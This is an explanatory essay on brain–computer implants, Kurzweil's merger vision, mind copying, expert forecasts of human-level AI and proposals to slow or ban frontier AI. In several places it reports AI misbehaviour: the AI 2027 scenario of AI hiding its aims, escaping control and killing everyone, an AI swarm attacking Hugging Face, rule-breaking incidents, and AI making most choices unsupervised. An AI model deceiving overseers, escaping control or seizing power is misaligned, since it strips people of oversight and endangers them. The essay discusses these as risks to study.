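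In November 2026, Synchron paused trials of the second version of its brain implant. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), citing Wired, attributes the pause to a fault in the lead that carries signals from the mesh tube to the implanted electronics. Synchron said it had found no safety problem and that the US regulator had not ordered the pause. The company still has to complete a larger trial before it can sell the device.

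In June 2026, a third company, Paradromics, implanted a wireless device with more than 400 electrodes in a 68-year-old woman who has largely lost her speech. She has since talked with her grandchildren by phone, according to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant*. The company plans to enrol ten people.

### Restoring a function and enhancing a healthy brain

The implant made communication about nine times as fast for the man with ALS, but it would slow down a healthy person. People talk at about 160 words a minute, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025). That is almost three times the man's speed and twice Neuralink's best. Typing on a phone is slower than both, at about 36 words a minute, but a phone can also take dictation.

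Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed with accuracy. Tesla Mag reports that an able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10, and that several Neuralink participants have reached that range and one has exceeded 10. For the man with ALS, an eye tracker did better than the implant on large targets, at 2.6 bits per second against 1.7, but the implant was much better on small ones.

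A patient who cannot speak may reasonably accept the risk of brain surgery for a chance to talk to his family, but a healthy person would be taking the same risk just to replace a keyboard. The trials offer little direct evidence about enhancement, because even a device that restored speech perfectly might only bring someone back to normal.

Kurzweil's cloud connection would also need to write to the brain. Current speech implants only read from it, although experimental devices in other trials stimulate the cortex to give people a sense of touch. Even a good two-way link may not be able to upload the skill of playing the piano, the philosopher's favourite example. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a pianist's skill depends on her hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so her pattern of brain activity would not fit someone else's body. Stimulation might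 still help a student learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether it could write plain facts into memory, which would matter more for Kurzweil's purpose.

### Ten bits per second

Musk claims that Neuralink's output will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" within a few years. He assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech, gives a reason to doubt this. It compares many human activities, from typing to memory tasks, and estimates that people process task-relevant information at only about 10 bits per second.

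One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and 10 bits are enough to choose among 1,024. For typing, the calculation is

information rate = characters per second × bits per character.

English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. A very fast typist, at 120 five-letter words a minute, types 10 letters a second, or about 10 bits. By the same rough method, conversation at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits a second, and Neuralink's 75 words a minute carries about 6. If the limit is how fast people can decide what to say next, a better implant could let a paralysed person communicate at the speed of conversation, but not much faster.

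The most obvious objection is that people produced all these results with ordinary bodies. Fingers and tongues are slow, so the experiments can't show how fast someone might express herself without them. Jiang accepts this and says only experiments can show whether people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings.

He still thinks a stream many times faster is unlikely, because brains evolved to control bodies. Brain volume varies several thousandfold across mammals, yet the main brain rhythms run at similar speeds. This may be because muscles work at about the same pace in every mammal, so a brain gains nothing by running faster than they do. The similarity of the rhythms is well documented, but the explanation is speculative, and neither would rule out a threefold or fivefold gain.

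The estimate also leaves out much of what the brain does. When someone turns a Rubik's cube, the estimate includes the choice of which face to turn but not the fine adjustments of the fingers, because these don't alter the result. An implant that controlled a robotic arm would have to carry some of that detail. More electrodes also help because the signal is noisy, and a system may need an enormous amount of raw data to recover a few bits reliably.

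An implant might also pick up words before a person has decided to say them. Paradromics reports that its device detects words its participant only imagines or hears. But people think of many things they decide not to say. Sending them all would not be communication, and if the user had to approve each one, her decisions would again limit the speed.

A few bits of information can achieve a lot if the listener understands the context. "Book the usual train" takes about two seconds to say and can set off a hundred actions by a capable assistant. This makes the limit much less serious for someone working with AI, but it also reduces the need for surgery, because she can give the same instruction aloud. Neuralink has built a feature that lets a participant call up Musk's AI agent, Grok, through the implant. It replaces speech for him, but a healthy user would gain little except the ability to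 give instructions silently.

A clear test would be whether a person with an implant could communicate at several times the rate of ordinary speech for a sustained period, composing the messages herself and without software guessing most of the content. If she could, that would show that her body had been limiting how fast she communicated. So far, implants have only approached the speeds that healthy people already reach.

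### Nanorobots and maps of the brain

Kurzweil expects nanorobots to reach the whole cortex without surgery, which electrodes cannot do. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated that the number of neurons researchers can record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Going from 256 electrodes to one for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take about 28 doublings, or almost 200 years at that pace. Progress could speed up, and a useful link would not need every neuron, but the number of recorded neurons has grown far more slowly than the price of computing has fallen.

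The medical devices that researchers call nanorobots are much simpler than the ones Kurzweil describes. In 2018, for example, scientists in China and Arizona folded DNA into tiny tubes that carried a clotting protein through the blood of mice. The tubes had no motor, radio or power supply. They drifted until a chemical signal at a tumour's blood vessels caused them to open.

A robot for Kurzweil's purpose would have to fit through a capillary less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide and stay near the neurons it monitors for years without blocking blood flow. It would also need enough energy to sense their activity and transmit the data through the skull. Synchron's implant shows that a device can record from inside a blood vessel, but it uses a vein wide enough for a stent and still needs a wire lead. Engineers would also have to make an enormous number of robots. Robots that copied themselves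 would solve this problem, but they might escape control and consume living matter to make more of themselves.

Emulating a brain from a detailed map would be a different route to a non-biological mind. In 2024, a large collaboration completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025, another collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

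A map of a brain's connections also does not fully explain how the brain works. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and they still cannot predict everything it does, partly because the wiring does not show how strong each connection is or how brain chemicals alter it. Modellers have used the fly map to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, but no one has shown that a model can preserve an individual animal's memories.

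The digital copies in Kurzweil's second step don't require a brain scan. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in the role of each person. The model's answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. A convincing-sounding You 2 therefore seems entirely feasible, but it could imitate someone's opinions well without having her memories or feeling anything.

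### Whether it would still be you

Suppose a computer could run an exact copy of your mind. If the scan left you unharmed, there would be two of you, and they would start to differ at once. You would not become the copy or see through its eyes, and you probably would not agree to die just because it existed. It is therefore hard to see how making a copy would save your life, though the copy might still be a person, with rights and responsibility for what it did.

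Gradual replacement seems different. In his 2010 paper on the singularity, David Chalmers imagined replacing 1% of a brain every month with parts that did exactly the same job. You would surely still be there after the first month, and no later month seems like the one in which you would disappear. Kurzweil finds this kind of argument persuasive and adds that our bodies already replace most of their material while we remain the same people.

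The same reasoning would wrongly imply that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed, since removing one grain never turns it into something else. After a hundred months, the brain would also be the same as a copy that engineers had built in a day. Someone who thinks that only the gradually replaced brain is you must explain why its history matters so much.

Chalmers's replacement parts only do what the old ones did, but Kurzweil wants parts that do far more, which raises a further problem. In the passage that Fortune reprints, Susan Schneider warns that people who make too many changes might end their lives without knowing it. Change alone can't be fatal, since people change greatly between the ages of five and fifty. But a mind with a million times its former ability would differ from the original much more than a fifty-year-old differs from their younger self.

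No experiment could easily settle this, because the enhanced person would remember your childhood and sincerely say that she was you, whether or not she was. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued from such cases that we should care about how much of our memory, character and intentions continues, which is a matter of degree, rather than whether we remain the same person. On his view, a modest implant would be no threat, but a millionfold enhancement might preserve so little that you would not have much reason to look forward to it.

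### Merging as protection

Musk has often presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI. He argues that people are already partly machines because they depend on their phones, and that the slow connection between person and phone holds them back. With a fast enough link, he says, AI would become an extension of human will and people would share in its power.

Merging can protect people only if the technology arrives before superintelligence does. Neuralink's speech trial runs until late 2028, and the company would still need larger trials in patients before anyone could reasonably test implants in healthy people. If superintelligence arrives around 2030, as many who fear it expect, almost nobody will have merged with AI. The argument for merging is stronger if AI develops slowly or governments slow it down.

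Connecting a person's brain to an AI does not make the AI's goals agree with the person's. People can benefit from an aligned AI through a screen, and an implant would give a misaligned one a connection to their brains. An implant could help with alignment if it showed the AI what people wanted more accurately than words do. But people sometimes decide against their desires, as when someone on a diet turns down food they crave, so an AI that acted on every desire it detected could serve people badly.

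Musk's best reply is that a less intelligent part can direct a more intelligent one. He points out that the cortex, which does our reasoning, spends much of its effort satisfying drives for food, comfort and sex that come from older parts of the brain. An artificial layer might serve the cortex in the same way. The brain shows that such an arrangement is possible, but its parts evolved together and have a common interest because they depend on the same body to survive. Engineers would have to create a common interest between a person and an AI.

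Competition would make it harder to keep the human part in charge. Suppose an AI takes a hundredth of a second per step of a task, and its human partner needs one second to approve a step. If she approves every step, the pair is about 100 times slower than the AI alone. If she approves one step in a thousand, the pair takes only 10% longer than the AI alone, but the AI makes 99.9% of the choices by itself. She could still contribute a great deal if she approved the aims and the most important decisions, and understood what she was approving. A faster connection would get her answer to the machine sooner, but it wouldn't shorten the time she needs to think.

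## What experts expect and how past forecasts fared

Whether people would have time to merge with AI, or to learn to control it, depends on when AGI arrives. Researchers have asked experts for their forecasts, and enough years have passed to check some of the earlier ones.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Respondents gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than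 people, would exist by 2042. The year for the same 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts several times a year, and also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and other world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

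The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, an outcome given an 80% chance. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's overall even-odds date is later.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) used a lower bar in an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups of experts about machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person.

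| Survey | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 experts | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
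| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Müller and Bostrom's joke that people predict AI "in 25 years or so" whenever asked no longer fits.

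Few experts now think human-level AI is impossible. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41% of the 123 people who answered said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and only 3.9% said that nobody could build AGI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The 2006 question set a higher bar, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

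### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks some of its respondents about occupations instead of tasks. They estimate when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2098, 56 years later than for tasks.

The two answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better could do every occupation too. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, and Zvi asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether researchers really expected to have AI that could do everything better than people and then leave it unused for generations. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. One possible reason is that "task" suggests something short and well defined, while "occupation"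 makes people think of a colleague who deals with whatever comes up.

Each respondent receives one of the wordings at random, so nobody has to reconcile them. The survey therefore gives two dates for when AI could replace workers, more than half a century apart, and neither deserves much weight. The change over time is more informative, because AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word. The date for occupations also moved, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 a year later and then to 2098.

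The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with wording. It asked panellists to predict what share of them would later say that AI progress up to 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid, and at first it reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who answers "60%" for moderate progress might think it 60% likely, or might be certain that 60% of the panel will choose it. Readers noticed, and the Institute revised its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

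### Who answers

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that people who worry about AI drive the survey results, though they might be more likely to reply and the response rate was 10%, or 15% in 2023. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and AI Impacts pays people to take part. In 2023 the median respondent saw a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

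Other gaps in the sample may make the dates too late. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These staff have seen unreleased models, though their money and careers also depend on rapid progress. Everyone answered before GPT-5 and later models were released.

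Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how much a forecast can depend on which experts are asked. People at conferences on AGI gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. Among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median was 50%. The two groups' dates for human-level AI were much closer together, at 2040 and 2050 respectively.

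The general public's expectations have moved in the opposite direction from the experts'. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that Americans surveyed in 2018 saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, a much earlier date than experts gave. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public now expects less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts.

### Whether current methods are enough

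In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

This result is evidence only about how AGI will come, although people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said that it already exists or will within five years. These figures add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have given both answers, presumably because they expect the breakthrough soon. The poll was small and used a looser definition of AGI than AI Impacts did, but it shows that someone can agree with the AAAI majority and still expect AGI by 2031.

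### What researchers expect to follow

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that an intelligence explosion might follow if AI did nearly all research and development, making technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct, and gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years. So researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but most of them have not expected superintelligence within a year or two of human-level AI, whereas *AI 2027* does.

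In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment rose to 10%, and the mean was about 18%. About a quarter of them put the chance at 25% or more. They were more worried about nearer problems, with 83% substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. They split almost evenly over whether the world should develop AI faster, slower or at the current speed.

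IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts revised their estimates over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, where a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. A single bad cyberattack might cause a loss that large.

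Economists expect much less change than AI's optimists or pessimists do. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about growth under three scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, moderate progress would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even with rapid progress, only the AI industry specialists expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity is much higher, at 20%.

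### Why experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Many had never encountered the main arguments for the second view. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same means, and the least worried experts knew the least about these concepts. The survey can't show whether learning about them makes experts worry more, because people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it.

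In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow disagreement about AI risk. It had 22 people with sharply different views work together for weeks. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They exchanged arguments, read each other's sources and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found about such events would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

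The two groups agreed much more about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. So the sceptics mostly accepted that AI could do such harm but doubted that it would happen this century.

Fisher and Severini think such disputes come less from technical facts than from people's beliefs about history and how technology changes it. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and said he was "mildly depressed". Such differences between people can't be the whole explanation, because Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in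 their forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The tool view's record

Sceptics have done worst when they said AI couldn't do a specific thing. Dreyfus, who had mocked the chess programs of the early 1960s, lost to a newer one in 1967. LeCun's "GPT-5000" claim was proved wrong in less than a year. Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, eight months before ChatGPT came out, though his complaints about reliability have proved more accurate than his headline. Williams, himself a sceptic about imminent superintelligence, says that responsible sceptics should stop naming things AI can't do.

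Forecasters who gave probabilities rather than calling things impossible were also too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters; *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes its design. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts in the relevant fields 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

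One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. A group that is usually well calibrated shouldn't be surprised that often in one subject.

Experts may again have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2025 the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If mathematicians accept that Alpöge and Claude's certified proof settles the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, this will have happened about a year after the forecast.

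Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd says he underestimated it too. In March 2025 he wrote that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype, but his figures for the end of 2026 turned out to be too low.

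The tool view has a better record on AI's effects on the world. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five, and the only correct one was the prediction of a gold medal at the Olympiad. Two of the four failures were about jobs: Hinton's forecast about radiologists, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence aren't a fair sample, but the pattern agrees with the adoption figures. Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast, that the large effects will take decades, is too recent to score.

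### The superintelligence view's record

Early believers in machine intelligence were badly wrong about dates. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the same year, I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Recent company leaders have missed by less. Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but even Anthropic reported only "over 80%" for its own code in May 2026. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen. The rule works reasonably well for code but fits Musk's prediction less well.

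Daniel Kokotajlo has the best record on this side. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. *AI 2027* applies the same method to the years after that. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses AI agents to speed up its own research. The agents outperform the best human programmers by March 2027 and OpenBrain's best researchers a few months later, and the company has superintelligence by the end of the year. Evidence then emerges that the AI is working against its makers. In one ending, the company continues developing it in a race with China, and the AI later kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

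AI 2027's self-assessment in February 2026 found that most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 had come true roughly on schedule, while the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. If the whole scenario ran at that pace from its publication in April 2025, superintelligence would take about 49 months instead of 32 and arrive in spring 2029.

That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, even though the forecasters graded it themselves. But the predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, and somebody who rejected the rest of the story could have made them. The disputed events, in which AI takes over research, hides its aims and escapes control, all come later. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo's team reported that new evidence had led it to shorten its timelines slightly. These timelines predict the arrival of an "automated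 coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects events to move more slowly than its scenario describes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and thinks it 25% likely by 2027 and 50% likely by 2034. He also gives even odds that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. If both medians were right, that would happen in about 2044. His forecast for society is therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than his reputation suggests.

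### Kurzweil's record

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed his 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI predictions, then recruited volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions independently, and they found fewer than half true or mostly true. Armstrong later organised an assessment of the book's predictions for 2019, and volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

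Some of the difference comes from vague wording, which lets a generous reader count a technology that exists somewhere as one that people commonly use. For instance, Kurzweil expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009. Speech recognition worked by then, but nearly everyone still typed. (He had founded a company that made speech recognition software, so he may have overestimated the demand.)

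Kurzweil has been much better at predicting what computers will be able to do. In 1990 he wrote that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did so in 1997. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looked eccentric in 1999, but he has kept to it while other people's dates have moved towards his. That doesn't make him right, but it does count against those who dismissed the date as absurd.

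His biological forecasts have mostly failed. He expected bioengineered treatments to have greatly reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009. In the late 2000s he thought longevity escape velocity was about 15 years away. He has since pushed the date to 2032, which is a bad sign. The 86% figure is no guide to such forecasts, because most of the predictions behind it are about computers.

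### From capability to social effect, danger and merger

The superforecasters had earned their reputation by predicting elections, wars and economic figures, but that experience didn't help them much with AI. Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another, and AI systems that make forecasts have the same problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, these systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

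Forecasts of social effect and danger largely take that form. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall estimate of 1.5%. If she raises the chance of AGI to 90% because of Kokotajlo's record, her estimate triples to 4.5%, which is a good reason to take the danger more seriously. But someone who agrees on the 90% and thinks AGI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe would estimate 45%, ten times as much, and a record of predicting benchmark scores is no evidence of which of them is right about what AGI would do.

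Forecasters also can't build a track record on extinction, because nobody would survive to score a correct prediction. People who believe in the danger correctly expected smaller events, such as the rule-breaking of July 2026, but neither they nor their critics have a track record on whether people could stop a superintelligence.

The tool view's record on social effects is stronger, but nearly all of it comes from AI that couldn't do whole jobs. If AI can soon do whole jobs, the experts who underestimated its capability could underestimate its effects too. However, economists expected modest growth even when Karger and colleagues told them to assume rapid AI progress.

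Kurzweil's record on computing gives some support to his forecast of when machines will reach human level. But the merger he predicts, a link between the brain and the cloud, depends on medicine, where he has repeatedly expected progress too soon. If both patterns continue, AGI will arrive well before people can merge with it.

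## What each view would have us do

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows which forecasts are right. Supporters of the three views want different decisions because they disagree about what the danger is and how much time is left.

### Resilience and ordinary regulation

Slow diffusion gives workers and companies time to adapt, but it doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can misuse a new model without reorganising a business first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, so governments should help defenders by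 investing in resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

This means using AI to find weak points in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws. It also means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker who gets instructions for a biological weapon from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Most of these precautions would also work against attackers who never used AI, so governments would waste little money if AI stopped improving.

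Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a precedent software that finds security flaws automatically. Anyone can download these tools, which for years have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders still benefited because they had fuller access to their own systems than attackers did.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Limits on who may build or release AI usually do at least two of these. It also argues that such limits are unlikely to last. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would have to license models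 and restrict open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

The contrast with uranium is overstated, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips that few factories can make. Narayanan and Kapoor regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. But they are right that chip controls mainly gain time, and that a cheaper training method would weaken them. Their case for resilience is much stronger when the attackers are human than when the attacker is an AI that could plan better than the defenders.

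If most harm comes from how people use AI, existing regulators can deal with much of it. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic system, for example, and a banking regulator can judge a program that approves loans. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, which requires better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that extreme risks are possible, but that researchers with limited resources should address more urgent harms first.

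People who want AI to remain a tool need a different programme, with rules against building any other kind of AI. They may therefore agree more with those who want to ban superintelligence than with Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Slowing down

People who expect superintelligence soon and doubt that developers will align it in time mostly want more time. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted these tools ready for later and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

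They turned to the government because they face a prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. If its rivals slow down, a company can win customers by carrying on. If its rivals carry on, a company that slows down loses customers and barely reduces the danger. Each company therefore carries on, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down.

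*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, made a fuller case for slowing AI development. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about agents that deceive or attack. Current models do show what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

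In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them:

- Companies assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- A company waits, possibly 60 to 90 days, before it uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
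- Companies meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The waiting period would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If training takes 90 days, a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, lengthens the generation time by about 16%, and a 90-day wait doubles it. If better methods cut training to ten days, the 90-day wait would multiply it by ten. The rule would therefore have its greatest effect in an intelligence explosion, when people would most need the time. It would slow research less than these figures suggest, because the company could keep using its previous model during the wait.

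Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes people can build it safely, or says whether he would want a pause that every country joined. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. That is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

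### A deal with China, a ban or a race

*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation, not a prediction. It proposes slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 instead of 2040 if the United States and China did not act. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says the plan depends on joint regulation.

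Even with this slowdown, change would be faster than anything people have lived through. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, says that the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* calls such growth absurd, partly because the public would revolt against the job losses. This is a serious objection to the scenario's economics, but even with slower growth, there would be reason for a deal if AI research could still accelerate inside a few companies. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made the more practical objection that the plan pays too little attention to what should happen if recursive self-improvement stalls.

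Others want to ban superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that over 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban. They would lift the ban only when scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US law that would make the ban permanent. Either ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence that regulators could apply before anyone had built it.

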